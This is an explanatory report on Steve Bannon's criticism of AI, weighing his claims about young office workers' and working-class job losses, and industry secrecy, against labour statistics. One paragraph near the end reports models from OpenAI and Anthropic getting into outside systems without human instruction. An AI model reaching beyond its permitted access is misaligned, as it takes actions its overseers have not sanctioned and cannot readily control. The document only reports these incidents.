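# Steve Bannon on AI, job losses and the working class

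## Who Bannon is, and what came before the warnings about jobs

Steve Bannon is an American political strategist and broadcaster who helped run Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Since 2025 he has also been one of the American right's prominent critics of artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that AI will take the jobs of young office workers first and then those of the working class, that the companies building it hide this, and that it gives power to a small number of technology owners. Trump's second administration has mostly favoured light regulation and heavy investment in AI, so Bannon's criticism is part of a dispute within Trump's own "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement.

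Bannon came to politics late. According to Becker's *Steve Bannon*, he had been a naval officer and an investment banker, and he made money at Goldman Sachs and in Hollywood. In March 2012 he became chairman of the right-wing news site Breitbart after the sudden death of its founder, Andrew Breitbart. He joined Trump's campaign as chief executive in August 2016, then served as White House chief strategist until Trump fired him in the summer of 2017. *Steve Bannon vows to demolish Elon Musk's political influence* (Confino, 2025) attributes the dismissal partly to an interview in which Bannon contradicted the president on North Korea and insulted Trump's trade advisers.

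His platform since late 2019 has been War Room, a daily political broadcast and podcast. NPR's Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, counted 22 hours a week, four each weekday and two on Saturday. The size of the audience is harder to establish. Bannon told The Harvard Salient, a student publication, that War Room was the second most popular podcast in the country every day and that its audience ran to millions, although YouTube, Spotify and Facebook had all banned it. He also says that Trump watches. The show has for years promoted the false claim that Democrats stole the 2020 election.

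Bannon calls himself a populist, meaning that he sets ordinary people against an elite that he believes rules in its own interest. He traces his populism to the financial crisis of 2008. He told the Salient that his father sold AT&T shares the family had held since the 1930s, because a television commentator had advised anyone who needed cash soon to get out of the market. In the same period, the government rescued Goldman Sachs, Bannon's former employer. He concluded that working people pay for the mistakes of the rich, and he expected a revolt.

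His economic programme follows from that. He wants lower taxes for the working class and higher ones for the wealthy, and he defended Trump's tariffs in April 2025 as a way to bring back well-paid working-class jobs, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Critics often point to the tension between his speaking for the working class and his Harvard MBA and houses in several states, but that has little bearing on whether he is right about AI.

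AI is software that does tasks that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing, translating or programming. Current systems learn to do this from very large collections of text, images and code. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Job displacement is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because a machine does the work.

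The part of that last definition about openings matters because an employer can shrink its junior staff without dismissing anybody, by leaving posts empty when people are promoted or leave. This hurts applicants who are never hired, and they don't appear in layoff notices. Bannon has forecast both that AI will reduce the number of junior office jobs and that it will cause mass unemployment. The second is a larger claim, because workers can be displaced in one occupation while another grows.

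### The thin record of 2024

War Room had a specialist on AI, its "transhumanism editor" Joe Allen, well before Bannon, its host, began to warn about jobs. Transhumanism is the project of improving human beings through technology, including links between brains and computers. Allen studied cognitive science and human evolution as they relate to religion at Boston University, and toured for years as a rigger at arena concerts, according to Lit Hub's *Joe Allen on Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. His book *Dark Aeon* came out in August 2023 under the imprint War Room Books, with a foreword by Bannon. In it Allen calls transhumanism "the great merger of humankind with the Machine", a process that begins with billions of people using smartphones and leads to brains wired to AI systems. He objects on religious and moral grounds, because he thinks people who make themselves part machine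 give up something that belongs to being human, and that they are drifting into it without deciding to.

Work did come up in Allen's commentary. In early 2024, the advertised topics on the podcast Hearts of Oak included large companies using AI to monitor employees' messages, and AI's effect on programmers' brains. Both concern what AI does to people who have jobs. Another topic was "The Merge", the joining of humans and machines.

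Bannon's best-known statement on jobs that year is an interview with the columnist David Brooks, which the New York Times published on 1 July 2024. In the excerpts that the historian James Livingston quotes in *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, Bannon describes working on mergers and acquisitions at Goldman Sachs, where he helped to sell companies and watched jobs leave the country for good. He attributes this to globalization, which his teachers at Harvard in the 1980s had treated as a law of nature. He says citizens carry all the duties of military service and taxes but get no bonus for it, and he wants them to own a share of the economy's assets as well as a larger share of its income. In these excerpts, he refers to technology only when he calls late-stage American capitalism "technofeudal".

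That interview appeared just as he went to prison. A court had convicted Bannon of contempt of Congress for refusing to appear before the panel investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Media Matters' *Days ahead of his scheduled imprisonment* (2024) has a transcript of War Room from 27 June 2024, a few days before he reported to the federal prison at Danbury, Connecticut. On that show, he focused on the prosecution of Trump's allies and the Republicans who, he said, had gone along with it. He taught civics to fellow inmates until his release in October, and was off the air for about four months, including most of the general election campaign.

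The evidence that Bannon linked AI to lost jobs in 2024 is therefore thin. The available material suggests that War Room objected mainly to the merging of people with machines, and that Bannon blamed lost jobs on trade and, by the end of the year, on immigration. But much of the material on machines comes from Allen, and while the foreword and imprint show that Bannon backed the book, they don't show which of its arguments he considered most important. War Room also runs for more than a thousand hours a year, so it may include relevant remarks that nobody wrote down.

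### The fight over H-1B visas

Two months after his release, Bannon was in a public fight with the technology industry over jobs, prompted by the H-1B visa rather than AI. The visa lets American companies hire highly skilled foreign workers for specialist posts. It dates from the Immigration Act of 1990, as The Daily Beast notes, and technology firms use it heavily. On Christmas Day 2024, Elon Musk, the owner of Tesla and X and the largest donor to Trump's campaign, posted that America had a permanent shortage of excellent engineers and needed more of them from abroad. Vivek Ramaswamy, who was to lead a government cost-cutting drive with Musk, added the next day that American culture was to blame because it prized popularity over achievement.

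Bannon answered on War Room on 27 December, calling the H-1B programme a "scam by the oligarchs in Silicon Valley", according to The New Republic's *Steve Bannon Joins War Against Elon Musk as MAGA Implodes*. He said firms took jobs from citizens and gave them to foreigners, whom he likened to indentured servants, for less pay. The following Monday he called for the deportation of H-1B workers, the immediate hiring of Americans in their place, and talks on reparations for what the companies "knowingly did to American tech workers", according to KMAJ's *Steve Bannon*.

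The economic argument can be separated from the abuse that surrounded it. A worker whose right to stay in the country depends on an employer is in a weak position to ask for more money or to leave. The employer can therefore pay less than a citizen would accept, and has a reason to prefer the foreigner even when a qualified citizen is available. Whether this harms American workers depends on whether there are enough qualified citizens. If Musk was right about the shortage, a visa holder fills a post that would have stayed empty and no American loses anything, but if the shortage is an excuse, the visa holder takes the place of an American who could have done the job.

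The New Republic attributed Bannon's position to nativism and racism, but accepted much of his account of why technology companies hire immigrants. It wrote that technology bosses want low-wage immigrants who will work long hours because their visa status is fragile. Agreement from a critic gives his account some support, but it is an opinion about employers' motives and not evidence of how many citizens lost work.

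Pay was only part of Bannon's objection, and his other arguments would apply even to foreign engineers on full American pay. In the interview with Inskeep on 17 January 2025, he said that "American citizens should come first in everything" and that the best and brightest had to come from among them. Trump had spoken of giving green cards (permanent residence) to foreign graduates of American colleges. Bannon proposed giving them exit visas instead, with a month to leave. He added that drawing the cleverest people out of poorer countries was an imperialist habit.

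Bannon lost this round when Trump told the New York Post on 28 December that he supported the visas, as Ma (2024) reported in Fortune. Trump had restricted them in his first term. In January, Bannon nonetheless told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that Musk had suffered a huge defeat, and he promised to end Musk's easy access to the White House by Inauguration Day. By then he was describing the disagreement as one about who governs. He said Musk's only aim was to become a trillionaire and turn the wealth into power.

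### From visas to software

Bannon brought AI into the quarrel as part of this wider charge against the technology owners. In a January 2025 interview with the New York Times, excerpted in Raw Story's *'Disgusting and revolting': Bannon scorches billionaire MAGA devotees in NYT interview*, he said that the owners wanted eternal life and were dragging the country back to feudalism. He gave AI as his example of where this led, saying, "We have no controls over this." The passage combines the old theme of remaking human beings with the newer one of concentrated power, but it does not mention jobs.

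They appear soon afterwards, in the early 2025 interview with the Salient, which followed a speech to a student conference at Harvard. Most of what Bannon says there about technology still concerns enhancement. He lists AGI, robotics, gene editing, quantum computing and chip design as fields that are converging on an "enhanced" human being. He predicts that perhaps a tenth of parents would enhance their children at first. Other parents, whatever their religion, would then see their own children falling behind and do the same even if they disliked the technology, and the share would quickly reach 30 percent.

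Between the list of fields and the forecast about parents, Bannon spends three sentences on work. He says that entry-level administrative and technical jobs, the kind people hold in their twenties, will be gone very soon, and that it is "not the blue-collar jobs going away". He introduces this as something he tells people all the time, so he had probably held the idea already. In the same conversation he calls himself a Luddite, or at least an admirer of what the Luddites attempted. They were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s to protect their trades.

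These lines show that Bannon was predicting the loss of junior office jobs some months before Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar forecast in May 2025 and gave the idea a much larger audience. In early 2025 Bannon described AI as a danger to graduates but not to manual workers. He later gave up that claim, and by the end of the year he was saying that AI could crush the working class.

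Much of Bannon's complaint about visas also appears in his later complaint about AI. In both, a technology company replaces American employees with a cheaper substitute, and the savings go to owners who are already very rich. Much the same people suffer first, since programmers and other technical staff compete with H-1B workers and do work that AI systems learned early. The word "knowingly" in the visa complaint also has a parallel in his later charge that AI companies understand what their products will do to employment and keep quiet about it.

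Bannon had to drop other parts of his argument about foreign workers when he turned to AI. Software can't be deported, and an appeal to put citizens ahead of foreigners offers no guidance when software could do the work. Bannon told the Salient that some "regulatory apparatus" would be necessary, an awkward position for a man who takes credit for the idea of deconstructing the administrative state. The scale is also different, because Congress limits most new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, while a company can run as many copies of a program as it can pay for. Musk's defence in December 2024, that there was a shortage of engineers, does not carry over neatly either, because a company that buys AI doesn't need to claim a shortage. It can say that the software makes its existing staff more productive, a claim that would need to be checked against labour data.

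Bannon spoke regularly about jobs from May 2025 onwards. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reports his warning of mass unemployment among people under 30. In October he signed a public statement supporting a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, organised the statement. On 6 November he mocked AI executives as incompetent outside a narrow field and complained that the country had bet its economy on them, according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector* (2025). Within weeks he attacked the administration's spending on AI infrastructure as crony capitalism, in remarks that AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* repeats from ABC News.

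By January 2026, populists who wanted to protect jobs from AI were one of four camps competing for the president's attention, a White House correspondent told Bannon on his own programme (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). By April, Allen was leading Humans First, a campaign group for AI regulation, with the activist Amy Kremer, according to StationLM's *Episode 5289*. The group later organised a letter, which Bannon signed, asking Trump to require government approval of the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* on the letter says that Bannon had by then been warning about jobs for more than a year.

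| Period | What Bannon stressed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Jobs lost to globalization and a better deal for citizens, while Allen covered the merging of people with machines |
| January 2025 | H-1B visas, the power of Musk and other technology owners, and the lack of controls on AI |
| May 2025 | Unemployment among entry-level workers under 30 |
| October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| November to December 2025 | Harm to the working class, and government backing for AI companies |
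| 2026 | Compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release |

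## The claim that AI will destroy office jobs and then working-class jobs

In May 2025, Bannon said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that administrative, managerial and technical jobs for people under 30 "are going to be eviscerated", and he called such entry-level jobs "so important in your 20s". The article focused on a forecast by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which Bannon discussed on War Room that week. He conceded there that AI "may have tremendous upside for man", but he wanted a review of the technology before it got out of control.

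By late November Bannon was talking about a much larger group, the working class. According to AlterNet, the ABC News reporter Will Steakin quoted him as saying that AI could "crush the working class". ABC News' *Inside MAGA’s growing fight to stop Trump’s AI revolution* (2025) also lists Tucker Carlson and Laura Loomer among the critics of Trump's AI policy on the right. ABC's report, quoted in Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy*, says Bannon had railed against unchecked AI "for years", though his known warnings about jobs were more recent.

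In December, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) added robots to the argument, describing a fear among Trump's keenest supporters that AI and AI-powered robots will take jobs before the country can prepare its workforce. It quotes Bannon on the "technocratic elite" and reports his warning about the jobs of the MAGA base, but it doesn't attribute the point about robots to him. His claim doesn't strictly require robots, because many working-class people answer phones or process forms, and software can do that work.

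Bannon was still making this argument in September 2026, when he and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders spoke at a conference in Washington. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), an opinion column, says they demanded a stop to AI because of the risks to jobs and the human species. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) describes their aim more mildly, as guardrails.

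The full argument has five premises. Bannon supplies only some of them.

| Premise | Who states it |
|---|---|
| AI can do entry-level office work | Bannon assumes it. Amodei points to language models that match or beat people at more and more tasks. |
| Employers will replace staff instead of assisting them | Amodei, who expected companies to shift towards automation within a couple of years. Bannon predicts the result. |
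| The change will outrun retraining | Amodei stresses the speed. Bannon says only that the country must "get ahead of this". |
| Losing a first job harms the whole career | Bannon implies it when he calls these jobs important. Aneesh Raman of LinkedIn says AI is breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder. |
| Robots will extend the loss to manual work | Axios, describing the fears of Trump's supporters. |

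### How many people Amodei's forecast covers

Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Official statistics have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs, so only the unemployment figure is easy to convert into a number of people.

Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment would mean another 10 million to 27 million people out of work at the same time. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force is everyone working or actively looking for work. The labour force was 170.7 million people in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and it shrank by about 178,000 in November, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*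 (2026). Ten percent of the November labour force is 17 million people, and 20 percent is 34 million. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's figures, gives 6.9 million unemployed in November, or 4.0 percent.

A year earlier the rate was 4.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), so unemployment has moved away from the forecast, which has about three and a half years left to run. The fall overstates the improvement, because the labour force shrank by 1 million people over the year. If all of them had stayed and looked for work without finding it, the rate would be about 4.6 percent again. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since people also leave to retire or study, and the Bureau's January updates to its population estimates can alone change the count. Even on this assumption, unemployment would be less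 than half of Amodei's lower figure.

Economists disagreed sharply about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients that the economy was at or near full employment, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described a "low hire, low fire" market. Long's description is more relevant to Bannon's claim about young people, because slow hiring hurts those looking for a first job even when layoffs are rare.

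### Young office workers

Bannon's premise that AI can do junior office work is the easiest to support. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, collects the relevant experiments. In one trial, programmers with an AI coding assistant finished tasks 56 percent faster. In a large call centre, an AI assistant raised the number of problems that novices solved per hour by 30 percent but did nothing for the most skilled agents. These experiments used earlier models, so they probably understate what AI can do now. They also measured people working with AI, which is weaker evidence for Bannon's premise than a test of AI working alone. Judgement can still matter a great deal. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, the weaker ones earned less than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they followed generic advice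 that didn't suit their businesses.

The most direct evidence of what employers will do with AI comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records covering millions of American workers from ADP, a company that processes wages for employers. The economists ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could affect, and then followed employment by age group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

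Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, covers data through June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of this widely quoted gap comes from growth in the other jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

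The gap is widening. On the same measure, it was 15 percent in the data to July 2025. Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* reported a 13 percent decline from the first version of the study, but that figure isn't directly comparable. The reduction has come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. In the scenario Amodei and others described in 2025, companies first stop creating jobs, then stop refilling them, and finally replace existing workers. The payroll records fit the early part of that sequence but show little sign of the last.

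How much of this is due to AI is uncertain, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and two papers that SIEPR cites find that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall between those two events. Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder to train beginners. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such influences, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. This weakens the claim that AI hurt young workers as soon as ChatGPT appeared, but it makes a later effect more plausible, because by then the models were better and more companies used them.

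The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, so a generally poor market for graduates may explain part of it. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys, and the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the economists set up the calculation.

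National figures for exposed workers of all ages show much less disruption. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed, according to SIEPR. The review also finds that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable, citing the Yale Budget Lab's October 2025 tracking. Over the past year, job advertisements for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations.

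New graduates are doing worse, with an unemployment rate that reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. The Bureau's rate for people with at least a bachelor's degree was only 2.6 percent in October, but it excludes people under 25, who are most of the people Bannon was talking about.

Bannon therefore picked the right group in early 2025, before the Stanford economists had published anything on it, and he was right about the direction. But "eviscerated" overstates a fall of 11 percent over three and a half years, especially since the share due to AI is uncertain.

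### Replacement and augmentation

The White House disputes the premise that employers will use AI mainly to replace people, and instead emphasises augmentation, the use of AI to make workers more productive. In a February 2025 speech quoted by Axios, Vice President JD Vance promised policies to ensure that AI had this effect, and expected workers to "reap the rewards with higher wages". Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, said in December 2025 that AI assistants would help productive workers make "a heck of a lot of money". David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that AI would bring growth and new jobs. The administration also expected that building the data centres and power supplies AI needs would create jobs in manufacturing, construction and energy.

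Anthropic found in 2025 that people used AI mainly to help with their jobs, which gave this argument some support. Amodei accepted the finding but expected this use to change quickly as companies adopted agents, AI systems that carry out whole tasks with little supervision.

Augmentation can also reduce employment, which Vance and Hassett leave out. The call-centre assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average, so a centre with the same number of calls would need about 13 percent fewer agents (1/1.15 = 0.87). It would keep all its agents only if it took on more work, perhaps because lower costs let it offer better service or win new clients. Whether AI helps workers as a group depends on that extra demand as well as on how the software affects each worker's job.

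The Stanford payroll records show that early-career employment in customer service has declined notably since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older representatives has stayed fairly stable or grown, according to SIEPR. Customer service is probably the best current example of a job that fits both of Bannon's claims, because it is office work that many working-class people do.

In Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5 percent of firms said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. A large Danish study found that AI changed workers' tasks but not yet their hours, earnings or employment. Another study found that companies' employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after they adopted AI, but AI may not have caused the growth, since growing companies may be more likely to buy it. Layoff announcements are poor evidence that AI is destroying jobs, because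 some employers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

The Stanford payroll study suggests that AI's effect on employment differs by job. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI mostly automates tasks. Where people mostly use AI to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. So the White House has evidence that AI augments workers, but mainly those who are already established.

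Vance's promise about wages has less evidence to support it. Rainey notes that hourly pay rose by 3 percent in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Many things affect wages and prices, and these figures can't isolate the effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment in jobs exposed to AI has so far been in employment, not base pay.

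### Retraining and the first job

Earlier technologies destroyed many jobs but eventually created more. Amodei expects a harder transition this time because of the speed of change and the range of work that AI can do. Gamble (2025), in *AI CEO Warns of Impending Unemployment Crisis Amid Rapid Job Disruption*, summarises Amodei's further point that AI may threaten specialised roles that take years of training. Junior employees who lose their jobs would normally be advised to train for more skilled work, but that is poor advice if AI will soon do that work too. However, employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations has held steady so far, which counts against this part of the argument.

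Businesses are adopting AI quickly but unevenly. About 20 percent of firms use it, according to the Census Bureau's survey, while more than 40 percent of employed people in a household survey say they use it at work. SIEPR compares this with personal computers, which firms bought in large numbers in the 1980s but which produced measurable economic gains only in the late 1990s. A similar delay would leave much more time for retraining than Amodei expects.

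The Stanford figures give a rough idea of the current pace, with the gap for young workers growing by about four percentage points in a year. At that rate, it would reach about 35 percent in mid-2030, at the end of Amodei's period. That would be very serious for the people affected, but it would fall short of the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs. The pace may change, and AI has been improving fast enough that faster growth in the gap is quite possible.

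In June 2026, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo and the former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb told NPR (2026) about their plan to help workers by funding shorter, affordable qualifications based on skills that employers want, with AI tutors as one way to teach them. It is too early to judge whether this works. Retraining laid-off workers would miss most of the young workers in the Stanford study, because employers never hired them.

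Those young people currently have other options. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent, and the early results Thompson described showed steady or rising employment in less exposed jobs such as home health aide. This is a reason to doubt mass unemployment, although a graduate who wanted to be a programmer may not consider care work an acceptable substitute.

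Bannon's point about the importance of a first job is harder to test, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a mechanism that would support it. They distinguish knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which AI reproduces well, from knowledge that comes with practice and mentoring. Young workers' employment has fallen in occupations that rely on the written kind, while experienced workers' employment has risen where practical knowledge matters more. Many people acquire that practical knowledge in junior jobs. If companies stop offering them, applicants can't easily gain the experience that employers still want, and the companies may eventually run short of experienced staff.

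However, the study compares age groups and doesn't follow individuals through their careers, and three and a half years would be too short to see lasting damage anyway. Official figures show no surge of people who can't find a first job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 813,000 unemployed people who had never worked before in September 2025 and 818,000 a year later (*Employment Situation Summary Table A. Household data, seasonally adjusted*, 2026). That count omits people who have stopped looking for work and graduates who once had a summer job.

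### Manual workers

The conservative activist Charlie Kirk accepted Amodei's warning in May 2025 but wrote that people who work with their hands would "likely be spared". He expected the first victims to be white-collar workers, who increasingly vote Democratic, and thought elites had been smug about their economic security for decades. Bannon had taken a similar position at the start of that year, saying that blue-collar jobs were not the ones going away.

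Kirk's forecast has held up better so far than Bannon's later one. Axios wrote in December 2025 that the data backed Bannon's fear, citing job losses in traditional manufacturing. But it blamed Trump's tariffs for those losses, so they were weak evidence about AI. The losses have also partly reversed. Manufacturing employment rose by 101,000 between December 2025 and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and by another 13,000 in November. Rainey credits some of the November growth to investment in AI, as the White House had predicted. Construction added 8,000 jobs that month. Some of this work depends on the building boom and may not outlast it.

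Unemployment by education shows a similar but noisy pattern. Among people aged 25 and over whose education ended with high school, the rate was 4.2 percent in September 2025, 4.4 percent a year later and 3.8 percent in October 2026. Among those who didn't finish high school, it rose from 4.3 to 5.8 percent between September and October. Single-month changes like these are partly due to small survey groups, and neither series shows a steady rise. Education is only a rough guide to the kind of work people do.

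Driving will probably be the first manual occupation to test Bannon's claim. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, Sanders points out that Waymo's driverless taxis already operate in ten major cities and that driverless lorries are on the roads in Texas. However, he is campaigning against the industry and doesn't count the drivers who have lost work. American employers in transport and warehousing added 104,000 jobs between February and October 2026, mostly for couriers and messengers, then cut 13,000 in November. Leisure and hospitality, another large employer of people without degrees, lost 31,000 jobs that month, but nobody quoted in Rainey's account of the figures blamed AI for that loss.

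## The charge that AI companies hide the effect on workers

In his reported remarks, Bannon does not directly say that AI companies are hiding job losses. He mostly implies it, and he mixes three complaints that need different evidence: that the companies say too little about jobs, that publicists have softened what executives say about their aims, and that outsiders can't see what happens inside the laboratories.

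Bannon came closest to making this charge about jobs in May 2025, when he told Axios, "I don't think anyone is taking into consideration" the damage to entry-level work. The remark accuses everyone, including politicians, employers and the press, of overlooking the problem, whereas hiding it would require knowing about it. Bannon had accused technology firms of knowingly harming American workers during the dispute over visas, so his audience may well have heard the same accusation here, but he didn't make it. In November 2025, Media Matters recorded him saying that he "wouldn't trust these people to do anything", which accused AI executives of incompetence, not secrecy.

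Bannon made the complaint about publicists on War Room on 22 October 2025, and it concerned superintelligence rather than staff cuts. It is hard to reconcile with what he had said earlier that year. He told The Harvard Salient that Silicon Valley had already told the public its goals. In an episode that Salon (2025) quoted in June, he cited "Dario, Musk, Altman" (the last being Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI) as saying openly that this was the "Big Bang time" for AI. He attacked their motives but accepted their description of the technology. Executives may have become more guarded between June and October, but Bannon would need examples to show it.

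Bannon made the complaint about closed laboratories most plainly on 10 April 2026, after reports about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In StationLM's transcript, he asked "What in the hell are they creating" and who had any control over it. He also alleged that politicians were taking money from the industry's political committees, and promised to start naming them. His guest Amy Kremer said that Americans were "completely in the dark", but she was complaining about federal officials, who had privately warned banks.

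This last complaint has the best support. In August 2026 the Republican senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury secretary about federal oversight of unreleased models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) states that an OpenAI model had got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction, and that several days passed before anyone identified it as responsible. The delay may show ignorance more than secrecy, and Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had inadvertently got into outside systems. Both cases concern security and bear on jobs only indirectly. Developers test models before release, so they learn before the public which office tasks the models can do, but the tests don't show how many people employers will then decide not to hire.

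### Whether Amodei's warning refutes the charge

The main difficulty for Bannon is that his best-known evidence, Amodei's forecast of May 2025, is a public warning by the head of an AI company. But Amodei also said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming, and that the producers of the technology had a duty to be honest about it. Axios added that other leading AI executives had told its reporters of the same fear in private. It gave no names or numbers, so nobody can compare these executives' private and public statements. If they were reassuring in public, they did roughly what Bannon implies.

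Some of Amodei's rivals made worrying predictions in public. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that his company would probably have AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people to write code. Soon afterwards Meta announced plans to cut its workforce by 5 percent. Altman was more optimistic, writing in a September 2024 essay that a lamplighter who saw today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. His belief that work will change for the better in the long run may be sincere. It would be concealment only if he privately expected something much worse, and Axios doesn't say whether he was one of its sources.

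Amodei's candour therefore refutes the claim that the industry as a whole hides the danger. A narrower claim about particular executives could still be true, but so far it rests on anonymous conversations.

Axios had more specific evidence about employers. It reported that companies everywhere were discussing whether to hold back job advertisements until they knew if AI could do the work, and that few would admit this publicly. It disclosed that its own managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they get approval for it. Applicants can't see a job that a company decided not to advertise. So employers in every industry are best placed to hide an effect on jobs, but Bannon aims his criticism at the companies that make the software.

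### Reasons to play job losses down, and reasons to play them up

An AI company that talks about mass unemployment invites regulation, taxes and public anger. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner pointed to the effect of Anthropic's Claude on software and human-resources jobs as a reason for AI executives to temper their public comments, according to Fortune (2026). In June Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, said that executives who brag about AI job cuts might as well "sign up for the Bernie Sanders manifesto", as a Fortune headline put it. Sanders was then pressing for public ownership in AI, so Karp evidently meant that boasting helps the industry's opponents. These remarks show that executives were under pressure to keep quiet, though they don't prove that anyone did so as a result.

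AI companies can also profit from alarm about job losses. They sell to employers, and a forecast that software will soon do the work of half the junior staff is close to a sales pitch. The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Salon that many of the industry's warnings were effectively marketing. He said talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise funds and gives them status. But he also said human-level AI might arrive sooner than he had once thought. On PBS's *Amanpour and Company*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accused the industry of "doom trolling".

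Amodei knew of this objection. He gave his warning after a day on stage promoting his company's latest models, and he suggested that sceptics ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" That is a fair reply, because a forecast can be both good for sales and true. He also raised the idea of a "token tax", under which the government would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it, and he noted that this was against his own economic interest. The proposal counts a little in his favour, though it would count for more if it had cost Anthropic anything.

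Employers have their own reason to exaggerate AI's effect on jobs. AI-washing means blaming AI for job cuts that an employer would have made anyway. A chief executive who has hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, can present layoffs to investors as a sign of efficiency. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs, 5 percent of its staff, and said that AI was "reshaping every industry". Even if that is true, it doesn't establish that software took over the work of those 500 people. Many analysts have accused executives of AI-washing, but it is difficult to prove in a given case because an outsider would have to know what the company would have done without AI.

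AI-washing is the reverse of what Bannon alleges, because it leads the public to believe AI has taken more jobs than it has. But one company could easily do both, by crediting AI for a round of layoffs when it speaks to shareholders and saying nothing about the trainee posts it has stopped filling.

### Amodei's change of emphasis in May 2026

A year after his warning, Amodei spoke differently about AI and jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that he talked about the Jevons paradox on 5 May 2026, while sharing a stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase. William Stanley Jevons, a 19th-century British economist, observed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Amodei applied the idea to labour, saying that if AI automates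 90 percent of a job, people do the other 10 percent, which grows to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive.

The factor of ten comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that Amodei also mentioned. Under this law, the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a tenth of the work still takes a person as long as before, the job can go at most ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time (1/0.1 = 10).

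As with the call-centre assistant, the effect on jobs depends on demand. If each lawyer can do ten times as much, a firm needs the same number of lawyers only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If they buy five times as much, the firm needs half as many. Lichtenberg adds that the partners of a large law firm could gain while first-year associates lose their document review work. These associates are the sort of young office workers Bannon was talking about.

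Amodei raised the main objection himself, saying that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and could cause a big disruption. New demand takes time to develop, and people who lose their jobs in the meantime still have to pay rent. He and Dimon both favoured government-funded retraining and some kind of wage support. Dimon's model was the help Washington offered workers displaced by the North American Free Trade Agreement, although he conceded that it had failed because the benefits were too hard to get. That precedent is unlikely to reassure Bannon, who built much of his politics on workers who lost their jobs to trade.

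Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the shift. Amodei may have changed his mind because of new evidence, or the warning may have become too risky while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit involving the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation. Employment among experienced workers had held up, which would justify a change of mind. But the political explanation is also plausible, and nothing Amodei said that day shows which is right. If the political explanation is correct, this is the closest thing to an example of an executive softening his message about jobs, though a mild one, because he repeated the warning in the same conversation.

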